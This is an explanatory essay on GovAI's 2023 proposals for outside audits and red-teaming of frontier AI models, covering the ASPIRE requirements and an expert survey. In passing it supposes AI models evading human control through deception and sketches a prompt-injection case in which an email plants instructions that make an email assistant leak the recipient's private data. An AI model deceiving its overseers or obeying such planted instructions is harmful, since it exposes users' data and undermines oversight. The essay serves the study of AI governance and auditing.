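# External scrutiny of frontier AI: GovAI's 2023 proposals and the ASPIRE framework

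## Why did "Frontier AI Regulation" call for outside scrutiny?

In external scrutiny of frontier AI, people who do not work for an AI company examine its most capable models, or the company itself, for risks to the public. They may be auditors, academics, government testers or specialists who attack a model to find its flaws. In 2023, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and their co-authors developed the idea in three papers. Allan Dafoe founded GovAI at the University of Oxford in 2018, and it has been an independent non-profit since 2021. It mainly studies the threats that general-purpose AI may pose to security.

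*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, May 2023) reported a survey of experts on what practices AI companies should follow, including third-party audits. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 6 July 2023) proposed rules for the most capable models, including outside scrutiny. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, November 2023) expanded the proposal for outside scrutiny into six requirements, called ASPIRE: access, searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. Of the three papers, *Frontier AI Regulation* makes the case for regulating these models.

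A frontier AI model is a highly capable general-purpose model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. A developer is a company that trains such models (called an "AGI lab" in the survey, after the goal of artificial general intelligence), and a scrutinizer is an outside person or body that examines them. A third-party model audit assesses a model, for example for dangerous capabilities. A third-party governance audit assesses how the developer is organised and makes decisions. Red-teaming is trying to make a model behave badly or show a dangerous capability in order to expose flaws. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Under structured access, a developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model only through an interface it controls.

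### Three problems with the most capable models

The definition of a frontier model includes the word "could" because Anderljung and colleagues wanted precautions to start before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. Their examples of dangerous capabilities include letting a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, and evading human control through deception. In mid-2023 they thought the models then in use were not this dangerous, but that regulators would be prudent to assume the next generation might be. They suggested around 10^26 operations of training computation as a first rough marker of a frontier model, and warned that better data and new algorithms could bring a developer to the frontier with less.

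"Frontier AI Regulation" called the first difficulty the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computation and data, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, had appeared suddenly in several language models. Other researchers dispute that interpretation, as the paper acknowledges. The argument does not depend on sudden jumps, because capabilities also grow after release, when customers train a model further on their own data, connect it to tools or find better ways to prompt it. Users also find faults after release. Years after GPT-3 first came out, one user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction, a minor fault that OpenAI's own testing had not revealed.

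The second difficulty, the deployment safety problem, is keeping a released model safe. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but determined users find ways around the refusals. The paper gives the example of an email assistant built on a language model. An attacker sends a message that looks harmless to the recipient but contains instructions for the model to pass on the recipient's private data, and the model may follow them. Harm can also depend on context that the developer often cannot see, since the same writing skill can produce a company's internal newsletter or a propaganda campaign. Developers cannot design safeguards against capabilities they do not know about.

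The third problem is proliferation, or the spread of models. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one costs far less, so many more people can misuse a model than can build it. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it gave only to researchers who applied. Within a week users had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. Other models in the paper took longer to spread. An outside group needed about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and few would call that spread harmful. Anderljung and colleagues say that their cases are not necessarily typical.

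The three problems are reasons not to rely on rules that apply only once a model is in use. Nobody can recall weights that are already on the internet, and a thief can take a model before its release. A single inspection before release would also miss whatever users discover in the following years. "Frontier AI Regulation" therefore concludes that regulation should cover development, release and the period afterwards. It also concludes that rules for particular sectors, such as law enforcement, are useful but would leave some of the gravest risks uncovered.

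This argument supports more and earlier testing, but it does not show that outsiders should do any of it, because a diligent developer could in principle test early and often by itself. The case for outsiders depends on other reasons, which the paper gives much more briefly.

### Where scrutiny fits in the scheme

"Frontier AI Regulation" proposes a system with three building blocks. With government support, safety experts, academics, companies and consumer representatives would write safety standards and keep revising them. Disclosure rules, monitoring and whistleblower protection would let regulators see how frontier models are developed. Governments would also need a way to make developers comply, which could be voluntary certification, penalties from a supervisory authority or, at the strictest, a government licence to release a frontier model and perhaps to train one.

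Audits are part of the proposals for standards, visibility and compliance. To help put standards into practice, Anderljung and colleagues want governments to help create a sector of testing and auditing organisations, partly by requiring tests and audits when they buy high-stakes systems. For visibility, regulators could audit companies against risk-management frameworks, directly or through third parties. For compliance, certification needs outside bodies that can judge whether a company meets the standards, and a supervisory authority may need the power to require audits and inspect sites. Most of these audits would examine companies and their procedures, which makes them closer to governance audits than to tests of a model.

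Scrutiny of the models themselves belongs to a separate list of four initial safety standards, which set out what developers would have to do:

- assess each model's risks, by testing for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, meaning how reliably the model does what its user or developer intends;
- engage external experts to scrutinize the model independently;
- let the assessed risk decide whether and how to release the model, with no release at all where severe risks remain;
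- watch for new information after release, and repeat the assessment when it arrives.

Outside experts come in after the developer has begun assessing its model but before it decides on release, while their findings can still change the decision.

Outside scrutiny also makes up for a weakness in the tests. In 2023, evaluations of dangerous capabilities were largely bespoke. Anderljung and colleagues hoped that they would become standardized and depend as little as possible on the evaluator's judgment. Until then, the results depend a good deal on who the evaluator is.

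### Two reasons and five conditions

Section 4.2 of "Frontier AI Regulation" gives two reasons for outside scrutiny. It helps make risk assessment thorough and objective, particularly when it happens before release, and it gives the public a way to hold developers to account.

Earlier parts of the paper support the point about thoroughness by showing that users kept finding things developers had missed. Objectivity depends on incentives. A contributor to the paper was blunter about these in the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Paper launch*, a post from the day of publication, writing that industry has "too many competing incentives" for governments to rely on voluntary compliance. Accountability would be a reason for outside scrutiny even if every company tested its models honestly and well, because without outside checks the public and its regulators would have only the company's word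 for the result.

Section 4.2 names two mechanisms. The first is third-party audits of both the procedure and the results of a developer's risk assessment. The second is red-teaming by external experts, including some from government agencies. A footnote compares the audits to practice in finance and construction, where large projects need an external auditor's sign-off. "Frontier AI Regulation" does not say whether an AI auditor could likewise hold up a release. Another footnote cites the May survey as evidence of expert support.

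Scrutinizers need expertise and practice with the newest models, because finding out what a new model can do still depends partly on skill. They need enough access to test for many kinds of threat under realistic conditions, including with the system features customers would get. They also need resources, information and time in proportion to the risk, because a shallow audit can give false assurance. The results should go to the public or an appropriate regulator, with due care for privacy, trade secrets and information that could help others build dangerous models. Because developers often update models after release, outsiders should be able to assess a proposed change quickly, before it takes effect.

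The condition on access fits poorly with the rest of the paper. It gives the tester the access of "a simulated downstream user", who reaches the model through the developer's product. But the proliferation problem concerns people who have the weights and can retrain the model or remove its safeguards. Testing with an ordinary customer's access would reveal little about what someone who stole the weights could do.

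"Frontier AI Regulation" also says little about independence. The heading of section 4.2 includes the phrase "independent scrutiny", but none of the five conditions specifies who chooses or pays the scrutinizers. Anderljung and colleagues made independence a separate requirement in the ASPIRE paper four months later.

### Who wrote the paper, and what critics said

The July paper has 24 authors, seven of whom listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, companies that the rules would probably cover. Three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. According to a note in the paper, authorship does not imply that the individuals or their organisations endorse every claim. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager acknowledged in GovAI's short summary, also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, that readers might suspect a bias toward industry, and they called this suspicion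 "healthy".

Critics concentrated on licensing. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had already asked Congress for an agency to license the most powerful AI projects, a request quoted in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. Four days after the July paper came out, Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, published *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a long reply that began as a red-team review of the paper. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose model, any more than of a computer or a pen, so the only way to prevent misuse is to keep the full model from the public and offer a restricted service. But whoever holds the full model, he reasons, has far more power than those who use the service, and can use it to build better models faster. In his view, licensing would entrench that advantage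 and hand enormous power to the licensing board. He would regulate the use of models rather than their development.

Enforcement is another difficulty. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan raised it in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology almost a month before the July paper. They point out that the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. On such a trend, they argue, licensing could be enforced for a few years at most before too many people were able to build a given model. Carpenter (2024) adds that simply copying the licensing model used for drug approval would suit frontier AI badly, partly because the product is hard to define.

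Anderljung and colleagues had conceded much of this. They would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggests possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They thought licensing could be excessive for the systems of 2023. Before strict enforcement, they wanted investment in standards and tests, expert staff for regulators, and as light a burden as possible on smaller firms. They warned that regulation can strengthen incumbents and that industry may capture its regulator, and suggested remedies such as a waiting period before officials may work for the companies they oversaw. They also accepted that regulating use might be better if millions of people could one day build frontier models.

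Howard claims that merely developing a model harms nobody. "Frontier AI Regulation" fairly replies that thieves can steal a model before release and that companies use models internally first. Open models are harder to reconcile with the scheme. The paper calls open release "an important public good" but would hold back potentially dangerous capabilities until developers can show that deployment is safe. Howard objects that nobody can guarantee an open model is safe, since anyone may retrain it. For the most capable models, the two positions conflict, and changing the details of licensing would not resolve this.

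The phrase "frontier AI" also drew criticism. Jack Stilgoe, who works on responsible AI, charged that the British government had let industry set the agenda for its 2023 AI summit, and said that OpenAI had coined the term. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023) traces it back further, to fairly neutral uses in 2018, many of them in Chinese news sources. "Frontier AI Regulation" added the link with danger in July, and by September the British government's AI taskforce was using nearly the same definition as GovAI. The paper admits that its definition is too imprecise for law, and that some of its authors would have preferred one based on novel and broad capabilities. The choice affects scrutiny, because a definition based on threats to public safety leaves out the harms that Stilgoe wanted to discuss, such as those in policing or at work. Section 4.2 narrows this gap slightly by recommending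 audits and red-teaming for AI models generally.

Few of these objections are to scrutiny itself. Kapoor and Narayanan want a diverse group of academics, companies and NGOs to evaluate leading models, and Howard would require audits before anyone connects AI to certain sensitive infrastructure. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford challenge scrutiny more directly in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They found that no US agency was well placed or well funded enough to audit AI. The alternative is to rely on private auditors, whose independence and accuracy they call "notoriously difficult" to secure. They also expect audits to be expensive and uniform criteria to be hard to agree on. The July paper's plan to build up an auditing sector addresses the shortage of capacity. It does much less about trust, because an auditor whom the developer selects and pays could meet all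 five conditions.

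## What does outside scrutiny need in order to work?

The ASPIRE paper, a short workshop paper by Anderljung and colleagues, treats AI governance as partly an information problem. Users choosing a product, campaigners pressing for standards and officials drafting rules all need reliable facts about frontier models, and they cannot rely only on what developers tell them. Anderljung and colleagues think such information is nearly necessary for good governance but far from sufficient. They are most interested in what a model can do, how controllable it is, and how it affects the world, for example by spreading disinformation or displacing workers.

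Outsiders can check what developers claim. For about fifty years, tobacco companies concealed data showing that their products were harmful and made fraudulent claims about safety. According to the paper, AI developers are likely to face similar incentives. Outsiders can also find what developers have missed, because a model can behave in far more ways than one company can test, and a company may prefer not to look. Checking a company's claims can require its internal records as well as its product, since testing cigarettes would not reveal what the manufacturer already knew. Finding new faults depends more on freedom to explore. The six ASPIRE requirements have to serve both purposes.

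### Access

Scrutinizers need to use the model and to know how the developer built it. An appendix to the ASPIRE paper lists the kinds of access they need, including:

- sampling, which means sending the model many prompts automatically and recording its outputs, along with the probability it gave to each possible next token (a word or part of a word);
- fine-tuning, or training the model a little further, which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts do not;
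- the base model, a version without the safety measures added for the public;
- model internals, the numbers the model computes between prompt and answer, which may help explain its behaviour;
- training data, or at least a description of its sources and how the developer cleaned it.

Scrutinizers need a model's token probabilities, not just its finished answers, to calculate its cross-entropy loss and perplexity, which measure how well it predicts a text. Cross-entropy loss is the average of −log *p* over the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to that average, using natural logarithms. If *p* were always 1/8, the perplexity would be 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

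Access to the base model fixes a weakness in "Frontier AI Regulation", which would give testers roughly the same access as an ordinary customer. With the base model and the ability to fine-tune it, a scrutinizer can estimate what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards. The developer can allow this through an interface, without handing over the weights.

Wider access makes leaks more likely, both of the model itself and of details that would help someone build a similar one. The paper proposes structured access, an idea it takes from Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022), which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, note that people can cheaply train an imitation on a stronger model's outputs, so even the ability to sample from a model can help someone imitate it. *Open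 Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed the effect of different kinds of access on theft and misuse as an open question.

The ASPIRE paper's access list draws largely on work by Bucknall and Trager, who also co-wrote the paper. They analysed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. Company researchers had internal access to the models they studied in 26 of their 37 papers, while academics had it in only one of 18. The search began with the publications of five AI organisations, so the sample probably overrepresents company research. Seven interviewees, all primarily academics, said they often chose projects based on the access they had. Missing information also undermined results. One researcher had attributed a model's behaviour to a particular training method, then learned that the developer had used a different one.

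Bucknall and Trager found that being able to sample from a model was enough for many evaluations of the time, though preferably with fine-tuning as well, while research into a model's internals needed almost every kind of access. They therefore recommend giving each project the least access it needs and reserving sensitive access for the most trusted researchers. The ASPIRE paper says much less about which items on its list each kind of scrutiny needs.

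The ASPIRE paper recommends that policymakers require developers to give secure access to scrutinizers vetted for expertise, independence and ability to keep dangerous information secret. It also proposes a research API that would let scrutinizers' software query models. A third party, such as the US National AI Research Resource, could run the API.

### Searching attitude

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, are easy to standardize and often informative. But they go out of date quickly, and developers can game them, much as Volkswagen designed cars to meet emissions standards only while regulators were testing them. Anderljung and colleagues want scrutinizers to try to "break" models by provoking undesirable behaviour, and to "stretch" them by finding the upper limit of what they can do, which is closer to a scientist's work than an auditor's.

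To encourage this, the paper recommends that several independent teams compete to expose a model's flaws, ideally with rewards for those that succeed, and that standards specify what to look for but leave the methods open. It also recommends legal protection for good-faith research, which researchers have good reason to want. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that New York University researchers studying Facebook's advertising algorithm received a cease-and-desist order, and that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action.

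In "Frontier AI Regulation", Anderljung and colleagues hoped for standardized tests that leave little to the evaluator's judgment, but they also wrote that evaluating advanced models takes "creativity and judgment" and described drawing out a new model's capabilities as an "art". Exploratory and standardized testing are compatible if exploratory work discovers a dangerous capability and a standard test then checks later models for it.

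Evidence from other fields supports using both. In one study that Raji and colleagues cite, food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time on how to apply the health code. In another, Belgian auditors made fewer errors after their standards became more rule-based. But very detailed standards can encourage box-ticking and leave auditors less able to handle unusual cases.

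Exploratory work is harder to use when a release depends on the result. If a search finds nothing, the model may be safe or the searchers may not have been good enough. The ASPIRE paper gives no rule for this case. "Frontier AI Regulation" partly addresses it with a category for models that have no discovered severe risks but notable uncertainty. For these it suggests tighter control of the weights and careful monitoring, perhaps for 12 months.

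### How much scrutiny, and when

Proportionality means that riskier models should get more scrutiny. In the ASPIRE paper, risk depends on a model's capabilities, the novelty of its design, its potential for accidents and misuse, the setting in which people will use it, and the number of people it may affect. Otherwise, a new and powerful system could go through a process designed for a minor one. The paper recommends a classification scheme similar to laboratory biosafety levels, with more oversight at each higher level.

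Nobody knows a model's capabilities before testing it, so the paper proposes setting the initial level of scrutiny from predictions based on earlier models and adjusting it as results come in. It also points to aviation, where changes to an existing aircraft get less scrutiny than a new design. But the Boeing 737 MAX, which the paper uses elsewhere as an example of failed certification, was a revision of an existing aircraft. A change that looks small can carry a large risk, and this could also be true of an update to a model.

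Scrutiny has a different use at each stage of a model's life. During development, outsiders can study smaller versions to predict what the full model will do, and check whether its capabilities are outgrowing the developer's safety measures. Before release, they can imitate malicious users and attack the safeguards, which helps the developer decide whether and how to release the model. After release, they can look for new capabilities and effects on society, which may lead the developer to restrict or recall the model.

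### Independence

The ASPIRE paper fills the gap that "Frontier AI Regulation" left on independence by asking developers to give up some control over four decisions. The first is who the scrutinizers are and how they are paid, since a developer that controls both can reward friendly treatment. The second is which questions scrutinizers ask and which methods they use, because the developer could otherwise put important subjects off limits. The third is what access they get, since whoever decides this can in effect veto the whole exercise. The fourth is what happens to the results, which are of little use if the developer can stop scrutinizers from reporting them.

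This requirement comes from Raji and colleagues, who compared audit systems in finance, environmental protection, health and other fields. They argue that when a company selects and pays its auditor, sets the scope and access, and has little obligation to act on the findings, the audit may in practice be no different from an internal one. An audit commissioned by HireVue, which sells AI tools for assessing job candidates, came close to this. HireVue controlled the scope, and the auditors reviewed the documentation for a single assessment but did not independently evaluate the company's data or models. Readers of the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

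Raji and colleagues also report the best evidence for any of the six requirements. In a two-year randomized trial, environmental audits were more accurate when auditors were paid from a common pool of money distributed by the government than when the audited firms paid them. Car owners who can choose their own inspectors tend to choose lenient ones. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient with factories they had inspected before. Replacing auditors regularly has a drawback, however, because an auditor learns more about a company over time.

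The ASPIRE paper recommends standard contracts, limits on non-disclosure agreements, a way to hold scrutinizers accountable, and standards of independence that cover all four decisions. It does not specify how much control developers should give up. Raji and colleagues are more specific, suggesting that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditors, or that a central fund pay them, and that an oversight board set rules and discipline auditors who break them.

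### Resources and expertise

Scrutinizers need time, money and computing power. According to the ASPIRE paper, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes resulted partly from a certification process rushed to keep up with competitors' delivery schedules. The paper recommends that scrutinizers earn enough to attract leading experts, and that developers supply computing resources, for instance as credits for using their models. Credits matter to academics such as the doctoral student who told Bucknall and Trager that running enough tests for statistically meaningful results could get expensive.

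The paper recommends at least six months of external scrutiny or red-teaming before the release of a frontier model, and longer as risks increase. Its precedent is GPT-4, which was evaluated for six months before release. But the paper does not say that outsiders tested GPT-4 for all of that time, so the recommendation may require considerably more outside scrutiny than GPT-4 received. The comparison with new drugs and aircraft, which can undergo several years of testing, does not show that six months is the right minimum for a language model.

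No single team has enough expertise to examine a general-purpose model. The paper recommends involving specialists as well as people from many disciplines, institutions, cultures and languages. Judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may take knowledge that only a few government bodies have. The paper therefore also recommends government help with national security assessments and public funding to train evaluators outside the companies.

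A case described by Raji and colleagues shows why breadth matters. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had tested facial recognition systems regularly for years without measuring how their accuracy differed between demographic groups. It began measuring this only after an outside audit, Gender Shades, drew attention to the problem. NIST found that the systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

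### What failed at Enron

The ASPIRE paper's main example of failed scrutiny is Enron, the seventh-largest publicly traded company in the United States, which went bankrupt in December 2001 after using hidden transactions to make its finances look better than they were. Citing Healy and Palepu's *The Fall of Enron* (2003), the paper blames the auditor's lack of independence, its incentives not to criticize the company, formulaic auditing standards, and a lack of expertise and resources on the committee that oversaw the auditor. By this account, the scrutiny of Enron lacked independence, a searching attitude, resources and expertise.

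Enron's collapse illustrates why outside scrutiny needs independence. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, slightly more than half of it for consulting. Andersen had helped to design some of the transactions that it then audited. In March 2001 a senior Andersen partner, Carl Bass, lost an oversight role on the Enron account at Enron's request. Andersen's staff had many misgivings about Enron's accounting but mostly kept them inside the firm, so their ability to find problems mattered less than what they felt able to report.

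Enron's audit committee lacked time and effort more than expertise. The Senate investigators found that Enron's directors had considerable knowledge of accounting. The committee's chairman was a former accounting professor, and only one of its six members in 2001 appeared to have limited familiarity with complex accounting. But committee meetings generally lasted one to two hours, and the chairman rarely contacted Andersen outside official meetings. The other members whom the investigators interviewed had never done so.

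Andersen also had excellent access, since its staff worked with Enron day to day. Proportionality arguably failed, although the ASPIRE paper does not mention this here. Enron's reported revenue jumped from $40 billion in 1999 to $100 billion in 2000, and apparently no director questioned the figures. Enron is therefore strong evidence that scrutiny needs independence, but weaker evidence for the framework as a whole.

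### Who pays, and how much is enough?

The ASPIRE paper asks developers to fund scrutiny while giving up some control over scrutinizers' pay. Doing both seems to require an intermediary that collects the money and decides who receives it, such as the central fund that Raji and colleagues suggest. For access, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that universities, government bodies or civil society organisations decide which researchers to admit. The ASPIRE paper mentions a third party only as a possible manager of the research API. Bucknall and Trager warn, however, that a body managing access could break competition law or concentrate power further in the leading companies. Even with an intermediary, developers would keep some influence as long as they supplied the computing credits.

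Apart from the six months, the paper sets no minimum standards for its requirements and does not weight them, so a regulator could not use it to decide whether excellent access makes up for weak independence. Raji and colleagues suspect that access may matter only when auditors are also independent, which is consistent with what happened at Enron. If they are right, adding up six scores would be misleading, because failing one requirement could cancel success on another. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) lets graders assess outside scrutiny using two indicators: whether independent experts review a company's safety framework and whether third parties audit its implementation. Neither indicator directly measures whether the reviewers had the access or time they needed.

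The ASPIRE paper also offers no evidence that meeting all six requirements produces better results. Its examples are mostly well-known failures, and without successful cases for comparison, they cannot show which requirements matter. Raji and colleagues offer better evidence, but it comes from other industries, and they call it selective and incomplete. "Frontier AI Regulation" proposed that results go to the public or a regulator, but the ASPIRE paper does not recommend requiring either, despite having "Publicly Accountable" in its title. Raji and colleagues propose a register of audit reports, with summaries available to the public or to vetted applicants.

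Anderljung and colleagues concede that they chose broad advice over concrete rules because the details depend on the political setting. They also acknowledge that scrutiny will probably miss some important risks, and that people may trust its results too much. Even accurate findings help only if they change decisions, which may require giving regulators and the public more power over developers. Enron's directors had the power to act, but they let the company's accounting practices continue after their audit committee heard in February 1999 that the practices "push limits" and were "at the edge" of what was acceptable.

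## How much expert support did third-party audits have?

In a May 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, 50 of 51 experts agreed that AI developers should commission third-party audits of their models. "Frontier AI Regulation" cites the survey as evidence of support for outside scrutiny. The survey is good evidence that people working on AI safety and governance liked the general idea, but much weaker evidence that they supported the kind of audit the ASPIRE paper later described, over which the developer has limited control.

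### How the survey worked

Schuett and colleagues invited 92 people and received 51 responses between 26 April and 8 May 2023. They chose sectors, then organisations within each sector, then experts within each organisation, and added some individuals from elsewhere, so the sample was not random. They judged expertise by signs such as publications and job roles, and also considered who would be available and willing to take part.

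Respondents rated 50 statements about what developers should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), or answered "I don't know". They had to answer 30 and could skip the other 20. The median respondent finished the whole survey in 11 minutes.

Every statement but one, that developers should notify each other before releasing powerful models, had majority support among the experts. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement, and the average rating was 1.39. High support for audits therefore means little unless compared with support for other practices. The table gives the results for seven statements about outside scrutiny.

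| What developers should do | Agreed | Disagreed | Average rating | Number who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission third-party model audits before release | 98.0% | 2.0% | 1.80 | 51 |
| Commission external red teams before release | 98.0% | 2.0% | 1.76 | 51 |
| Increase external scrutiny in proportion to capabilities | 94.1% | 2.0% | 1.58 | 51 |
| Publish results or summaries of external scrutiny | 89.5% | 2.6% | 1.42 | 38 |
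| Commission third-party governance audits | 86.5% | 2.7% | 1.34 | 37 |
| Give independent researchers API access to released models | 84.3% | 5.9% | 1.22 | 51 |
| Let researchers from rival developers examine models before release | 59.0% | 15.4% | 0.72 | 39 |

The percentages include "I don't know" answers, but the averages don't. For model audits, 43 people strongly agreed, seven somewhat agreed and one somewhat disagreed, so the average is (43 × 2 + 7 × 1 − 1) / 51, or 1.80. This tied for the third-highest average among the 50 practices. But the highest average was only 1.90, and six other practices also had 50 people in agreement. With so many ratings close to the maximum, the survey cannot show whether experts preferred audits to the other popular measures.

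Experts in the survey supported some kinds of scrutiny more strongly than others. While 84% strongly agreed with model audits, only 46% strongly agreed with governance audits. Schuett and colleagues suggest this may be because fewer people knew about governance audits. Scrutiny by rival developers was among the least popular ideas in the survey, and 18% of those who answered did not know what to think of it. Rivals have the necessary expertise but also a commercial interest in the result.

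Nearly 90% of those who answered also wanted developers to publish at least a summary of what outsiders found, with exceptions for proprietary or dangerous information. The ASPIRE paper does not recommend requiring publication.

### What "commission" leaves open

The full statement on model audits was that "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." A developer could do this by choosing and paying a friendly auditor, limiting its questions and keeping its report private. The ASPIRE paper recommends that developers give up some control over all of these decisions. Experts could agree with the statement whether they wanted regulators or developers to choose the auditors, so the 98% agreement is not evidence for or against independent audits. The same is true of the statements on red teams and governance audits, because they also use the word "commission".

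The statement also doesn't define a threshold for "powerful", set a standard for models to meet, specify what auditors should examine, or attach any consequence to a bad result. A developer could commission an audit, learn that its model was dangerous and release it anyway. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have had different dates in mind, with some thinking of the present and others of a time when AGI is near. They also say it is unclear how scrutiny should increase in proportion to capabilities, since this could mean larger red teams, a combination of methods or more time.

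The five conditions that Anderljung and colleagues set for outside scrutiny in July are much more demanding than this. Their footnote accurately reports the survey's percentages for audits, red-teaming and researcher access. The survey had no statement on auditors' expertise or the access they should have, so the footnote supports the general proposal but not its details.

Some experts wanted more than commissioned audits. On 5 May, while the survey was still open, 21 of the people invited to take it attended an online workshop with its authors. Participants suggested a system in which a third party would check whether developers followed best practices and could voice concerns more freely. They stressed the need for enforcement and listed what makes an auditing system robust as an open question. The published summary does not show how many participants held each view.

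As of January 2026, developers could still substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that used non-public information, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The paper defines "frontier AI auditing" as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with continuing evaluation against standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Someone could have agreed with the 2023 statement without supporting audits this demanding. Raji and colleagues had warned in 2022 that "mere insistence for audits is not enough" without institutions that let outsiders do the work properly.

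### Who answered

Twenty-five of the 51 respondents (49%) worked for developers, a category that included Microsoft and Meta. They were therefore rating rules for their own employers. Schuett and colleagues report the figure as 43.9% because respondents could choose more than one sector, and they divide by the 57 answers instead of the 51 people. Nobody reported working in government.

Developers' staff agreed with the statements more than others did. Their average rating was 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. Schuett and colleagues found these differences statistically significant overall, though not for any single statement.

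The overall result looks more certain than it is. The survey used a Mann-Whitney U test, which compares every value in one group with every value in the other, so the U statistic cannot exceed the number of pairs. With 25 people from developers and 13 academics, there are 325 pairs, but the reported U is 325,295. The test must have treated each rating as a separate observation, although one person could give 50 ratings and someone who rates some items generously is likely to rate the others generously too.

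Support for model audits hardly differed between the groups, averaging 1.80 among developers' staff and 1.82 in both academia and civil society, so the overall result does not depend on people from industry. The groups differed more over which outsiders to involve. Developers' staff were keener than academia and civil society on API access for independent researchers (1.38, against 1.00 and 0.82) and on scrutiny by rivals (1.22, against 0.33 and 0.17), but less keen on notifying a government before release (0.55, against 1.45 and 1.00). They may prefer scrutiny that does not involve the state, but the groups are too small to establish this.

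The respondents also include people who co-wrote or advised on "Frontier AI Regulation", so when that July paper cites the survey, it is partly citing their opinions. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, seven co-wrote the paper: Shahar Avin, Joslyn Barnhart, Tantum Collins, Gillian Hadfield, Lewis Ho, Robert Trager and Jess Whittlestone. Anderljung and colleagues thank another seven for feedback or input, including Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder. The overlap may be larger, since 18 respondents remained anonymous. Markus Anderljung and Jonas Schuett co-wrote both the survey and the paper.

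Removing all 14 of these respondents would hardly change the percentage, because at least 36 of the other 37 agreed with model audits. Even if all 41 people who did not reply had opposed audits, the 50 who agreed would still be a majority of the 92 invited.

The choice of whom to invite is a more serious problem. Schuett and colleagues say their list was probably biased towards experts they already knew, and that it leaned strongly towards specialists in AGI safety and governance. They add that the field is small and that the 92 people on the list include a large share of its leading experts. This is a fair defence if the survey is meant to measure opinion within that field. But people outside it may know more about how audits work in practice, and Schuett and colleagues recommend that later surveys include safety engineers and experts from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

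### Agreement in principle

In May 2025 the Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of the survey. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that both evaluators rated the paper highly, and disclose a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) warns that the sample may contain too many safety-minded people. It also mistakenly says that the survey found support among governments, though no respondent reported working in one.

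The first evaluator's main criticism was that respondents could agree with a practice without considering its drawbacks. *Unjournal evaluation of towards best practices in AGI safety*, a post that quotes both evaluations, includes the question of whether respondents would still support red-teaming or audits that "significantly delayed product releases". This matters for the ASPIRE paper's six-month minimum because an expert might strongly support a two-week audit but oppose a six-month one, and the survey would have recorded only the support.

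The second evaluator questioned the choice of statements. Schuett and colleagues took some of them from what developers already did or planned to do, so developers' staff may have been approving their own employers' policies. Model audits, for example, came from plans that OpenAI had announced. This could help explain why people at developers agreed more on average. *New Survey*, GovAI's summary of the results, describes the same pattern as higher agreement among the experts closest to the technology. Readers could take this to mean that knowing the technology well leads people to support the practices, which the survey did not test.

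Schuett and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. They suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement, and noted that they had not asked respondents for their reasons. But they called the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", because others could work out the details of the practices that had broad support.

The defence is reasonable if the survey is used to decide which practices deserve more work. It is less convincing if the survey is used to support a particular policy, because people often disagree about the details of audits, such as who pays the auditor and whether a bad result can stop a release. One of the evaluations also found the paper's statement that its findings suggest developers need to improve their risk management overstated, because the survey collected opinions about what developers should do and did not measure what they were doing.

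### Later surveys

The post about the Unjournal evaluations calls for a similar survey with more careful sampling and questions. It cites one later, partly overlapping study, an expert survey on measures against systemic risks from general-purpose AI. Depending on the type of risk, 62% to 87% of the experts surveyed judged third-party audits before release to be effective. Audits were among the highest-ranked measures, along with risk assessments before release, which 70% to 86% judged effective. At least 91% thought each of the measures was technically feasible.

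Experts valued audits in both surveys but ranked them differently. In the later survey, they rated reporting safety incidents and sharing security information as the most effective measures, with 70% to 91% agreement. In 2023, both measures had lower average ratings than model audits, at 1.72 and 1.49. The wording of the questions may explain some of the difference, since experts can think that developers should commission audits but doubt that audits do much about a particular risk. Agreement on audits was as low as 62% in the later survey, which suggests that many experts had such doubts about at least one type of risk.

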